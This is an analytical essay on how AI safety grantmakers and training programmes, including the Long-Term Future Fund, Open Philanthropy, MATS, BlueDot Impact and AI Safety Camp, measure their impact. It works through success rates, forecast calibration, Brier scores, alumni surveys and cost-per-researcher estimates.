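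A simple example shows when a lower success rate is good news. A fund chooses between safe grants, which succeed 90% of the time and are worth 1 unit when they do, and risky grants, which succeed 10% of the time and are worth *V* units. If *x* is the share of risky grants, then

success rate = 0.9 − 0.8*x*

average value per grant = 0.9(1 − *x*) + 0.1*Vx*

A success rate of 74% means that a fifth of the grants were risky, and a rate of 48% means that slightly more than half were. The average value per grant then depends on *V*:

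| Success rate | Average value if *V* = 20 | Average value if *V* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 74% | 1.12 | 0.82 |
| 48% | 1.48 | 0.69 |

The fund with the lower success rate does more good if a risky success is worth 20 units, but less if it is worth 5. The two kinds of grant are equally good when *V*, the value of a risky success, is 9, and we can't tell from the success rate whether the true value is above or below that. We also can't safely infer from a low success rate that a fund made bold choices, because a fund that chooses bad projects will have a low rate too.

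Sempere gave a similar answer in the comments. Failures should make a donor more optimistic only if safe grants are worth much less than the average risky one, and if risky grants either succeed hugely or achieve nothing. Sempere doubted the second condition. An organisation that does policy research, for example, is likely to have many small and medium successes on the way to any large one, so repeated failures should lower a donor's opinion of it.

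The word "expected" in the grades is also ambiguous. Another commenter set aside the unknown grants and found the rest split roughly evenly, with six better than expected, five as expected and six worse. The commenter took this as a sign of good calibration, meaning that the fund had a realistic idea of how its grants would go. But if "expected" meant the average value of a bet with a 10% chance of success, about nine grants in ten should fall short. An even split would make more sense if Sempere was mostly grading delivery, such as whether a planned workshop took place. The stated standard, whether a grant achieved its purpose, suggests that he was.

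The table is therefore compatible with almost any total value. One commenter noted that a single grant could account for 99% of the impact, and that it could even be one graded "not as successful as hoped for". Another wanted an extra grade for grants that did extremely well, because all that mattered, in their view, was whether any grant earned it. Sempere agreed that the review needed more grades and called the lack of any measure of total value one of its weakest points.

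Grading more grants would help, because 23 are too few to find very rare successes reliably. If one grant in 50 is a large success, a sample of 23 has about a 63% chance of containing none (0.98²³). *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* gives the fund's lifetime grant total as just under $35 million, so Sempere graded about 2% of the money. An evaluator testing the hits-based argument would do better to examine each of the fund's largest apparent successes closely.

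The fund paid Logan Smith $40,000 for six months, originally to build tools to help with alignment research. The work that followed resembled Anthropic's published research on sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Linchuan Zhang, a fund manager, described the grant in the report by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues on grants from May 2023 to March 2024. Zhang thought that such work by Anthropic and by independent researchers was among the most meaningful progress in AI safety in 2023. A senior figure in the field strongly disagreed about the independent work, arguing that Anthropic's came out at around the same time and was the only version convincing enough for others to build on. Zhang found this plausible and admitted to lacking the technical expertise to settle it.

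If the senior figure is right, the field would have had the technique at about the same time without the grant. The fund might still deserve some credit if, as Zhang believed, Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had supported. Whether the grant was a large success depends on details like these, which are unlikely to turn up in an online search.

### What the fund recorded and what it published

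The fund knew much more about its grants than it published. In the December 2020 question session, Adam Gleave, then one of its managers, said that the managers scored each application from −5 to +5, where 0 meant no impact and 2.5 was the threshold for funding. They also looked back informally at grants that had been controversial or had turned out especially well or badly, and examined a grantee's past work in detail when the grantee applied for more money. A renewal is therefore a kind of favourable grade. The fund renewed its support for Miles more than once, most recently with $121,575 in the period to March 2024. But most grants paid for one-off projects or career changes, so a grantee who never received a second grant may still have done well.

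Gleave wanted to use the scores to find out whether the fund should look for agreement among its managers or back anything that one of them was excited about. It could test this by checking how grants had turned out when the managers' scores were far apart. By 2024, according to Zhang and colleagues, the fund generally leaned towards funding a project if one manager was very excited and the others were neutral. The fund does not appear to have published any test of whether such grants did better.

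Small grants are expensive to evaluate relative to their size, the reason Gleave gave for never planning to examine them all. The fund also grew much faster than its staff. It spent $1.4 million in 2020, according to EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), and about $10 million on some 250 grants in 2022, according to *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*. In that discussion, Habryka estimated that the equivalent of one and a half full-time people handled about 250 grants a year. Zhang wrote there that funders in this field ought to have careful retroactive evaluations and detailed estimates of what their grants were worth, but that "we aren't very competent."

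Donors mostly saw payout reports, which list the grants and explain some of the choices. The report by Zhang and colleagues also describes results for a few highlighted grants. Joshua Clymer, for example, received $1,500 for computing power and published a test in which models that learned to follow instructions on easy tasks often failed to follow them on hard ones. Zhang chose the highlights because they were interesting and covered a range of the fund's work, so they aren't a representative sample. Another 25 grantees, who received $790,251 in total, asked to remain anonymous, and 13 more, who received $529,819, asked the fund not to report their grants publicly, so a search like Sempere's would miss them.

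### Closure

The fund's managers announced on 11 August 2026 that they were closing it. No full retrospective seems to have followed the promises of 2024, and the announcement, *Closing the LTFF*, doesn't mention one. The chair's main reasons were that other funders now make many grants in AI safety and that the managers had work they considered more valuable. Another was that the unusual grants the chair liked best created legal and reputational risks for the fund's parent organisation.

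About a quarter of the remaining money, some $0.9 million, was to go to the successor, the Transformative AI Fund. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* promises quarterly reports with impact assessments, and asks donors to judge the new fund by them. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) does not treat the group's favourable 2023 evaluation of the old fund as a guide to the new one.

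The old fund's chair believes its record mostly reflects particular people's judgement. If so, a separate record for each manager is more useful than an average over the whole fund, and these records still matter because several of the managers continue to make grants. Habryka, who was on the team whose grants Sempere graded, now runs Lightcone Commons, a platform that was to distribute most of the fund's remaining balance and expected to give out $15 million to $25 million in its first round. It uses the Survival and Flourishing Fund's method, in which funders choose how much to defer to each evaluator. The old fund's scores and progress reports could help funders decide, if the old fund's managers combined the two.

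## Open Philanthropy's forecasts of grant results

To grade the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, Sempere had to infer the managers' expectations from the fund's published reasons. Open Philanthropy's staff often record their expectations beforehand as probabilities, then check later whether the events happened. Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts* dates the practice to early 2016 and describes it as a way to bring out the predictions already implicit in grant decisions. In 2022 the organisation published an analysis of 743 results from all its causes, including farm animal welfare and vaccine research, with no separate figures for AI.

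### How staff record a prediction

The staff member who investigates a grant writes an internal case for it, with an optional section for predictions. Each prediction is a row in a table, with a probability, an event, a date and a space to mark the result as "true", "false" or "not assessed". In *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, Prieto (2022), who worked at Open Philanthropy, showed some sample rows to a workshop run by the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research group. One row gave an 80% chance that the institute would hire at least two postdoctoral researchers by July 2022. Another gave a 40% chance that it would run a workshop on forecasting existential risk. Prieto was speaking at that workshop and had marked the prediction as true.

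Once Open Philanthropy approves a grant, the predictions go into a database. The investigator usually scores them when the grant comes up for renewal, or after the due date if it doesn't. The database then shows investigators how often their predictions have come true at a given level of confidence, such as 70%.

Open Philanthropy published a few of its early predictions. Its *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) describes a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch a research centre led by Stuart Russell. Open Philanthropy gave a 50% chance that, two years later, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think the centre had a reasonably good reputation.

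This prediction is a weak test of a research centre. The grant supplied about $1.1 million a year, and Russell thought a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year. One adviser's favourable opinion was enough to meet the other condition. The centre could have met both conditions without discovering anything useful. If the prediction failed, the score alone wouldn't show which condition the centre had missed.

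### The 2022 results

By 16 March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 were due for scoring. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analysed the 743 that staff had marked true or false. Staff had declined to assess another 115, for example because the wording was too vague or checking would have taken too long. The other 487 were overdue, mostly because staff were waiting for a decision on renewal.

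Forecasters are well calibrated if events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time, events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, and so on. Prieto grouped the predictions by their stated probability:

| Stated probability | Predictions scored | Came true | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 5 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 10 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 20 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 24 | 40% |
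| 40–50% | 151 | 69 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 86 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 65 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 5 | 63% |

The share of predictions that came true rises steadily with the stated probability until the last row. Prieto concluded that the organisation was reasonably well calibrated overall, but overconfident above 90% and possibly between 70% and 80%. The 70–80% row includes predictions of exactly 80%, and staff liked round numbers, so the average forecast in that row was probably above 75%.

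Only eight predictions were above 90%, and three of them failed. If each had a 95% chance of coming true and they were independent, three or more would fail less than 1% of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. But eight predictions are too few to tell how large the overconfidence is. By Prieto's method, the 90% credible interval for the true rate at which such predictions come true runs from about 34% to 83%. Staff made such confident predictions so rarely that correcting them would hardly change the overall result.

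The overconfidence may extend beyond that row. A reader commenting on Open Philanthropy's forum copy of the analysis pointed out that unlikely events (the two lowest rows) happened slightly more often than forecast, and likely events (the three highest) happened slightly less often. Prieto agreed and fitted a straight line to the calibration curve. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's line has a slope of 1, and a slope below 1 suggests overconfidence. The slope's 95% confidence interval was 0.77 to 0.996, which Prieto took as stronger evidence of overconfidence than two other checks had given.

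### The Brier score

The Brier score measures how far a set of probabilities was from what happened:

Brier score = [(*p*₁ − *y*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *y*₂)² + … + (*p*ₙ − *y*ₙ)²] / *n*

where *n* is the number of predictions, *p* is the stated probability of each event, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who gives every event a 50% chance scores 0.25.

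Two of the published predictions came with enough information to score them. When Open Philanthropy (2017) described a grant to 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, it included forecasts of how much the organisation would raise from other donors by 1 February 2017. It raised about $1 million. Prieto's workshop row supplies a third prediction for the example:

| Prediction | Probability | Result | Squared error |
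|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours raises at least $750,000 | 70% | True | (0.70 − 1)² = 0.0900 |
| 80,000 Hours raises at least $1,250,000 | 35% | False | (0.35 − 0)² = 0.1225 |
| The Global Priorities Institute runs the workshop | 40% | True | (0.40 − 1)² = 0.3600 |

The Brier score is the average of the three errors, 0.5725 / 3 ≈ 0.19. That beats guessing 50% each time, but three predictions are far too few to judge a forecaster's accuracy. The first two also depend on the same fundraising total, and the investigator made them less than seven weeks before the deadline, when much of the money may already have come in.

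The mean score for all 743 predictions was 0.217, modestly better than the 0.25 for always guessing 50%. The median was 0.16, the score for giving a 60% chance to something that then happens. A quarter of the predictions scored worse than a 50% guess would have. Untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, scored 0.21, and the community on the forecasting site Metaculus averaged 0.15. This comparison is loose because those forecasters answered different questions and could revise their answers, whereas Open Philanthropy's staff made each forecast only once.

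Three quarters of Open Philanthropy's focus areas scored better than 0.25, which means about a quarter did no better than chance. Prieto didn't name those areas, so readers can't tell whether AI was one of them.

Long-range predictions were about as accurate as the rest. About half of all predictions were for no more than two years ahead, and 13% were for at least four years ahead. Prieto suspected that staff avoided long-range questions that seemed too hard. If so, the result doesn't mean that the distant future is as easy to predict as the near future. Staff also showed no sign of having become more accurate over time.

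### Good calibration with little information

A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything about individual grants. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, gives the example of someone who assigns 50% to every statement in a set where half are true. This person is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones.

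Suppose five of ten proposed projects would succeed, and a funder can afford only five. One adviser gives all ten a 50% chance. Another gives an 80% chance to five projects, four of which would succeed, and a 20% chance to the other five, one of which would succeed. Both advisers are perfectly calibrated. But the first gives the funder no basis for choosing between projects, and choosing at random would produce 2.5 successes on average. Funding the five projects the second adviser rated highest would produce four. The advisers' Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.16 respectively.

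Prieto split Open Philanthropy's score into its parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

0.217 = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between the share of forecasts that came true in each row of the table and the share that came true overall, which was 51%. Uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is that overall share. Miscalibration was close to zero, but resolution was only about 15% of the highest possible value, 0.25. So staff had a realistic idea of how often things go to plan, but were much less able to predict which things would.

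Muehlhauser explained that people can become well calibrated through training and reflection, but that good resolution requires research into each question, and staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes. A commenter suggested that staff may also have chosen the questions they were most unsure about. About a third of the scored predictions had probabilities between 40% and 60%, which fits either explanation. If the commenter is right, resolution was low partly because staff asked useful questions, since a forecaster could easily raise it by adding some predictions that are almost sure to come true and others almost sure to fail.

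Even high resolution wouldn't show that staff can tell good grants from bad ones, because an investigator might correctly predict every hire and publication for a project that does nothing for safety. The predictions also cover only the grants staff recommend, so the results include no comparison with the proposals they turned down.

### Who keeps the score

The investigator who made a prediction usually also decides whether it came true, because they are the grantee's main contact. Even honest investigators may choose events that are easy to predict or give themselves the benefit of the doubt when the wording is ambiguous. In the 80–90% row, changing four of the 34 "true" verdicts to "false" would lower the success rate from 83% to 73%.

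The scored predictions aren't a random sample either. The unscored predictions waiting for a renewal decision belong to active grants, which may have gone better than grants that ended, so the true rate among unscored predictions could be higher than 51%. Prieto also formed the hypotheses after looking at the data and called the analysis "narrative speculations" rather than a scientific test.

Most of the published examples concern milestones, such as opening offices in two more European countries or hiring analysts within three months. Others are about whether Open Philanthropy will want to renew the grant or whether a trusted expert will think the work is very good. None is about how much a grant will reduce the risk of a catastrophe, or what would happen without the grant. Only 2% of the predictions describe something bad happening, so the results provide very little evidence about whether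 staff can foresee a grant doing harm.

The Brier score also weights trivial and important events equally. Prieto warned in the talk that good foresight doesn't guarantee good decisions, and said that some colleagues saw little value in predictions so far removed from decisions. One idea was for investigators to spend less time on individual grants and more on broad strategic questions.

### A fixed record of expectations

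Forecasts give an evaluator a record of what the funder expected before it knew the result. Such a record would have made the argument over the Long-Term Future Fund's video game grant easier to settle. If the game never appeared after the manager had given it a 15% chance of appearing within two years, the fund had knowingly taken a risk, but if the manager had put the chance at 90%, he or she had seriously misjudged it. Without a number from 2022, readers had to rely on the manager's later account.

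Funders can also use a record like this to test hits-based giving. A funder that expects one risky grant in ten to succeed can record that forecast for each grant, define what would count as success, and later check whether about 10% succeed. Open Philanthropy's long-shot predictions came true slightly more often than forecast, 11% of the time against an average forecast of 6%, but there were only 44 of them and nothing indicates that those that came true were large successes.

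These benefits depend on somebody scoring the predictions, and outsiders benefit only if the funder publishes them. Tereick (2024) announced in *New Grantmaking Program* that a dedicated team would run Open Philanthropy's internal forecasting and occasionally publish what it learned, as Prieto had in 2022. No later analysis of the organisation's accuracy seems to have appeared. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026 but still makes some forecasting grants through other funds. According to the fund's page, its grantmakers often make predictions about grants.

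### Forecasting at other funders

The Long-Term Future Fund had no formal forecasting system in 2020. Habryka had found that a useful set of predictions for LessWrong took at least five to ten hours to write, and thought getting five argumentative fund managers to agree on the wording would take even longer. A colleague suggested a much less time-consuming forecast of whether a trusted person outside the fund would rate the grant at least 7 out of 10 a year later. This would also have kept the person who recommended the grant from scoring it.

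GiveWell, which recommends grants in global health, publishes forecasts about them and has invited outsiders to challenge those forecasts (GiveWell, 2024). According to *Winners of the Forecast with GiveWell Series*, three GiveWell researchers judged each outsider's comments without seeing the commenter's name. One of the three was the researcher closest to the grant, but outsiders could still supply evidence that this researcher had missed. Prieto thought outside help would be harder to arrange at Open Philanthropy because much of the information is confidential and grantees might resent demands from strangers.

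Automated forecasts can reduce the work for staff. FutureSearch's *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* describes estimates for AI safety funding proposals, each giving the probability of a specific outcome. The system that produces them searches the web but does not contact applicants. FutureSearch warns that the system may overlook a red flag that hardly changes the probability but matters a great deal to a donor.

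The research done for a forecast may be more useful than the probability itself. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* include one for a 2024 proposal from Timaeus, an AI safety research group. The most important finding was that Timaeus had since merged into a large new nonprofit and was no longer a separate organisation short of money.

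## MATS, BlueDot Impact and AI Safety Camp: counting people who enter the field

Several of Open Philanthropy's published forecasts were about whether a grantee would hire enough people. The main result of a training programme is the people it trains, because donors fund courses and fellowships in the hope that participants will do safety research they wouldn't otherwise have done. Three of these programmes have published figures on what their participants did next.

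MATS is the most selective of the three. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in its summer 2026 fellowship, where each fellow works under a mentor, often from an AI company or a safety nonprofit. The autumn fellowship offered ten weeks of research, a stipend of $5,000 a month, $8,000 a month for computing power, and free housing and meals. BlueDot Impact grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021 and has raised $71 million. More than 10,000 people have taken its free online courses.

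AI Safety Camp started in 2018 and puts people into small teams for part-time research projects, which now take place online. It has never had a grant from a major funder, according to *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an audit of 17 training programmes. In one fundraising appeal, made while 130 people were working on 26 projects, AI Safety Camp warned that the programme would probably end without the money.

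The programmes serve different people. BlueDot's courses are mostly introductory, while many MATS fellows already have research experience, so a lower cost or higher success rate doesn't by itself make one programme better than another.

### The MATS surveys of 2024 and 2025

In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. It received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of these respondents, 49% had jobs or internships in AI alignment (giving AI systems the goals their makers intend) or control (limiting the damage a system could do if it had other goals). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%.

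Alumni with good news are more likely to answer a survey like this. If 60 of a programme's 100 alumni were still in the field, and 60% of them replied but only 30% of the others did, the programme would get 36 replies from people still in the field and 12 from the rest. It would then report that 75% of alumni were still in the field, when the true share was 60%.

The response rate implies about 157 alumni, and the 78% represents 56 people. If none of the alumni who didn't reply worked on alignment, the true share would be 36%, and if all of them did, it would be 90%. Other evidence points to the upper part of that range. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS, and estimated that around 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety. Clay warned that the estimate was rough because it relied on quick judgements about what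 counted as AI safety. MATS has since reported about 80% for its own alumni.

Only one respondent (1.4%) was working on AI capabilities, research that makes AI systems more powerful. MATS first published a figure of 7%, based on five people. It then removed two who hadn't finished a programme in the period and two who replied too late to be included in the statistics. Including the late replies, the figure is three out of 74, or 4%.

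MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 replied. The results appear in an unsigned analysis of MATS alumni, one of 31 analyses in a collection dated 10 May 2026, *MATS fellow selection* (2026). The collection names no author or publisher. It draws on internal application records and mentors' private evaluations of fellows, so it almost certainly comes from MATS staff or someone working for them. (A note in it about a faulty form ends with "Saved to project memory", which suggests that an AI assistant did part of the work.)

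The analysis groups 106 of the respondents by the latest cohort they attended. Fellows in cohorts 5.1, 6.1 and so on stayed for an extension after the main programme. The last column below comes from MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, which uses a list of fellows' papers that doesn't depend on who answers a survey.

| Latest cohort | Replies | Published | Received funding | At an AI safety organisation | At a leading AI company | Published, by the separate list |
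|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 10 | 70% | 90% | 90% | 80% | – |
| 5.0 | 6 | 100% | 83% | 83% | 50% | 54% |
| 5.1 | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| 6.0 | 11 | 64% | 45% | 100% | 91% | 62% |
| 6.1 | 12 | 83% | 83% | 100% | 67% | 94% |
| 7.0 | 10 | 70% | 30% | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| 7.1 | 20 | 75% | 30% | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| 8.0 | 15 | 40% | 20% | 100% | 87% | 48% |
| 8.1 | 18 | 33% | 22% | 94% | 100% | 63% |

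Some of these groups are tiny. In the 5.1 cohort, one different answer would change a percentage by 25 points. The analysis also treats a blank answer as a "no", so someone who skipped the funding question counts as unfunded. This lowers the rates, while missing responses from less successful alumni raise them. Nobody has estimated the size of either effect.

The employment figures are hard to believe. Across all the cohorts, 95% of respondents are listed as working at an AI safety organisation and 81% at a leading AI company. Someone on a company's safety team could reasonably be counted in both groups, but the 81% doesn't fit the results of MATS's follow-up of the 5.1 cohort, about five months after the extension ended. MATS reached 18 of the 36 fellows. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, three had no job, and only one had joined a leading AI company, in a role outside safety.

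The table lists all four people from the 5.1 cohort who answered in 2025 as working at a leading AI company. They may have changed jobs in the meantime, but the column more likely measures something looser than current employer. The text of the analysis gives a range of 50% to 80% or more for AI safety organisations, although the lowest figure in the table is 83%. The rough estimate of 80% from other sources is a safer guide.

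The survey's publication rates are more reliable. For the cohorts from 5.0 to 7.1, 78% of respondents had published something, compared with 73% of the fellows on the separate list. Respondents seem to have been only slightly more productive than the other fellows, although in the 5.0 cohort all six respondents had published, compared with 14 of the 26 fellows on the list. The latest cohorts have lower rates mostly because those fellows had had little time to publish. The 8.1 cohort's rate is 33% in the survey and 63% on the list, probably because many of its papers came out in the months between the survey and the list.

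Respondents also named the ways MATS had helped them. The table in the analysis records 32 mentions of research or technical skill, 30 of a stronger CV, 24 of professional connections, 21 of a reference from a mentor and 13 of one-to-one support from staff. The text next to the table wrongly describes connections and the CV as dominating the list, with skill mentioned less often. The writer may have meant that connections, CVs and references add up to 75 mentions, but one person could have given all three answers.

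The order matters to a donor because better research skills add to what the field can do, while a better CV may only help someone get a job that another applicant would otherwise have taken. In the 2024 survey, too, more alumni credited MATS with improving their skills (49%) than with giving them credentials employers could recognise (38%).

### BlueDot's count before and after a course

BlueDot's most detailed evidence concerns an AI alignment course that its staff ran in 2022. They offered places to 342 of 450 applicants, at a cost of £440 per student. From the application forms and CVs, they estimated that 18 of the 342 (5%) were already working on AI safety. In early 2024 they searched for the same people online, sent them a survey, and counted 123 (36%) who were working on AI safety more or less full-time.

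The organisers then went back to the 105 newcomers' applications. Twenty had shown no interest in a career in AI safety, and the organisers believed that most of these would not have entered the field without the course. The other 85 had already wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans to do so. The organisers thought the course had helped this group find good jobs sooner and do them better.

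How much credit BlueDot deserves depends almost entirely on those 85 people:

credited share = (20 + 85*w*) / 342

where *w* is the fraction of their later safety work that would not have happened without the course. The total cost was about £150,000, so each value of *w* also gives a cost per newcomer:

| *w* | Newcomers credited to the course | Share of the 342 | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
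| 0 | 20 | 6% | £7,500 |
| 0.1 | 28.5 | 8% | £5,300 |
| 0.5 | 62.5 | 18% | £2,400 |
| 1 | 105 | 31% | £1,400 |

A *w* of 1 would mean that all 85 would have given up on AI safety without the course, which is very unlikely for people who had applied with plans to enter the field. Someone who entered a year earlier because of the course, and who stays for ten years, has a *w* of 0.1. If only the next five years of research matter, because AI is advancing so quickly, the same head start gives a *w* of 0.2, and the credited share rises to 11%. A value near the bottom of the table therefore seems more plausible, unless the course made people much better at their jobs.

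Even 6% may be too high. The organisers claimed only that most of the 20 depended on the course, and in 2022 they had no reliable record of who attended, so some of the people they counted may have dropped out after a week or two. The field also grew quickly between 2022 and 2024, and ChatGPT's release in that period made many people think about AI for the first time, so some of the 20 might have become interested anyway. The figure could also be too low, because an online search could have missed people whose safety work wasn't public.

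BlueDot Impact now advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of a course. As Thomas-Walters points out, it doesn't define an impactful role, give the number of graduates or explain how it counted. The figure is hard to reconcile with BlueDot's estimate, on the same web page, that only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well. A quarter of its more than 10,000 alumni would be a large part of that field. Perhaps many alumni never finished a course, or the 25% applies only to recent ones, or "impactful" covers much more than AI safety.

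### What AI Safety Camp pays for a new researcher

AI Safety Camp was the only programme in Thomas-Walters's audit that had paid outsiders to assess it and published the whole result. The organisers paid Arb Research, a consultancy, $10,000, and Holton and Yagudin published their findings in January 2024. They disclosed that Arb's two directors, one of them Yagudin, had attended the camp. Holton investigated independently, but the directors and the camp's organisers could comment on a draft.

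A survey of participants from every camp drew 24 replies, a response rate of about 10%. Because surveys attract people with strong opinions, Arb also traced the careers of 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all of which had run online. It found 21 who had published nothing on AI before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, not counting the camp project itself or any follow-up to it. Arb then removed those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, since they might well have started publishing without the camp. That left eight people, or 7.9%, who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp.

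The survey gave a higher figure. Four of the 24 respondents (17%) believed the camp had been pivotal in their move into alignment research, and another eight called it a nudge in a direction they were already taking. If no one who failed to respond had changed careers because of the camp, the rate would be 4 out of 249, or 1.6%. Holton preferred the career-search figure and settled on a range of 5–10%, with 70% confidence.

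That is a sensible reading of thin evidence. From chance alone, eight out of 101 is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%. The method could also overcount, because some of the eight might have become researchers anyway, or undercount, because the second step removed experienced AI researchers whom the camp may have drawn into safety. It also misses anyone who works on safety without publishing. The survey is harder to interpret because one of the people who called the camp pivotal was Gavin Leech, Arb's other director. The assessment presents Leech as typical of the researchers the camp produces.

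To turn the rate into a price, Arb used the organisers' proposed budgets for future camps, which ran from $60,000 to $300,000 a year, and assumed 100 participants:

cost per new researcher = budget / (participants × conversion rate)

| Conversion rate | $60,000 budget | $300,000 budget |
|---|---|---|
| 20.8% (all 21 people who began publishing) | $2,900 | $14,400 |
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
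| 1.6% (survey, counting silence as "no") | $37,000 | $187,000 |

The two middle rows are Arb's own estimates. The top and bottom rows use the same formula with the highest and lowest rates Arb could have taken from its career search and its survey. Arb's summary gives only the range of $12,000 to $30,000, which the organisers repeated in their appeal to donors. Donors therefore saw a narrower range than the evidence supports.

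The formula also combines a conversion rate from past camps with the costs of future ones. The fourth camp had only 32 participants, excluding project leaders. A camp three times that size may attract less committed people or give each of them less attention. The price also excludes the unpaid time of participants and project leaders.

Arb compared the camp with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund. It estimated that the fund spent about $80,000 a year on an existing researcher and $53,000 on someone learning the necessary skills. Holton tentatively concluded that creating a new researcher did slightly more good than funding a typical project. Ryan Kidd of MATS objected that donors can't treat the two as alternatives, because new researchers need both funding and training. Kidd thought that training and mentorship were usually scarcer than money.

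The size of the later costs supports Kidd's objection. A donor who spends $30,000 to bring someone into the field and then $80,000 a year for five years has spent $430,000, and the camp accounts for 7% of that. Whether the person's research is worth $80,000 a year matters much more to that donor than whether the camp cost $12,000 or $60,000 for that person. The cost of entry is the main consideration only if somebody else, such as a university or a company, pays the salary, and Holton recognised that this would change the answer. A cost per researcher also counts everybody equally, a weakness that estimates in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) try to correct.

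### Asking participants what would have happened

All three programmes' evaluations rely partly on what participants believe they would have done otherwise. In the 2024 MATS survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. If "possibly" means a 20% chance and "probably" means 70%, the expected share of publications due to MATS is between 16% and 55%, depending on how many people gave each answer. Ten per cent of alumni thought MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months.

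The same survey found that 30% of alumni would have taken part without the stipend, which was then $4,800 a month. Thomas-Walters considers this possibly the most significant result in the report, because people willing to do research unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. MATS may therefore be taking credit for choosing determined people. This is a fair worry, but the answer directly shows only that these alumni didn't need the stipend. They may still have needed the mentor, and their willingness to work unpaid suggests they valued the rest of the programme.

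Some individual accounts are more persuasive because they concern something specific. Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, a safety lab that tests AI models, is certain that Apollo would not exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus said that the research his group pursues would probably have started anyway, but that MATS brought it forward by more than a year. Both were well placed to know how their organisations began, but neither could know whether other people would have set up something similar.

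AI Safety Camp's organisers list two founders and four employees of Apollo among the camp's alumni, while MATS names Apollo first among the start-ups its alumni co-founded. Both lists could be correct, but adding them would count Apollo twice. Such overlaps are common, since 139 of the 647 people in Clay's data had attended more than one fellowship. One commenter on the Arb assessment had gone from AI Safety Camp to MATS and then to a grant for independent research.

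An organiser of the camp mentioned a second report, for which Arb would ask people who had attended several programmes how they would divide the credit among them. Neither that report nor a later study of BlueDot's 2022 course seems to have been published. Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 programmes, including these three, had published a comparison between participants and rejected applicants, even those who narrowly missed a place. Only two had published the response rate of the survey behind their claims.

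Thomas-Walters also noticed that the best-funded programmes tended to share the least detail. Kidd replied that AI Safety Camp had commissioned its assessment because its fundraising was going badly, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to do so. Kidd added that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS but had not published them. However good those investigations are, other donors and applicants can't use them, and outsiders can't check them.

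MATS directs tens of millions of dollars a year towards AI safety research, but its job advertisement *Impact Analyst* (2026) describes the organisation's understanding of its own impact as more qualitative than it should be. The analyst is to estimate the value of an additional fellow or mentor, using "counterfactual, marginal impact" instead of raw counts.

### Whether more people is the right goal

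Kidd describes MATS's main goal as getting talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, including many who would get there eventually. MATS could therefore have a large effect without adding anybody to the field in the long run, so a count of new researchers doesn't fit its goal. A better measure would be how long people take to reach their first safety job, compared with similar people who didn't attend.

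Counting placements can also overstate a programme's effect, because an employer that hires a MATS fellow might otherwise have hired somebody just as good. Suppose a programme places 40 people who would never have entered the field without it. If employers would have filled 30 of those jobs with equally good candidates, the field has gained ten researchers, plus whatever the 30 displaced candidates do instead. The same problem arises when a funder claims credit for a project that another donor would have supported. Thomas-Walters found that only one organisation, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, had come close to examining whether its placements displaced other candidates. It counted 15 placements in which the employer had not otherwise been considering the person it hired.

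A programme can help employers without adding anyone to the field, because it saves them the work of finding and testing candidates. Counting career changes does not measure this benefit. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that they gave the most weight to having worked with a candidate or having a strong reference from a trusted colleague, both of which a fellowship provides. Some of the organisations suggested four-week trials purely for assessment, which would let them see four or five times as many people but leave less time for research.

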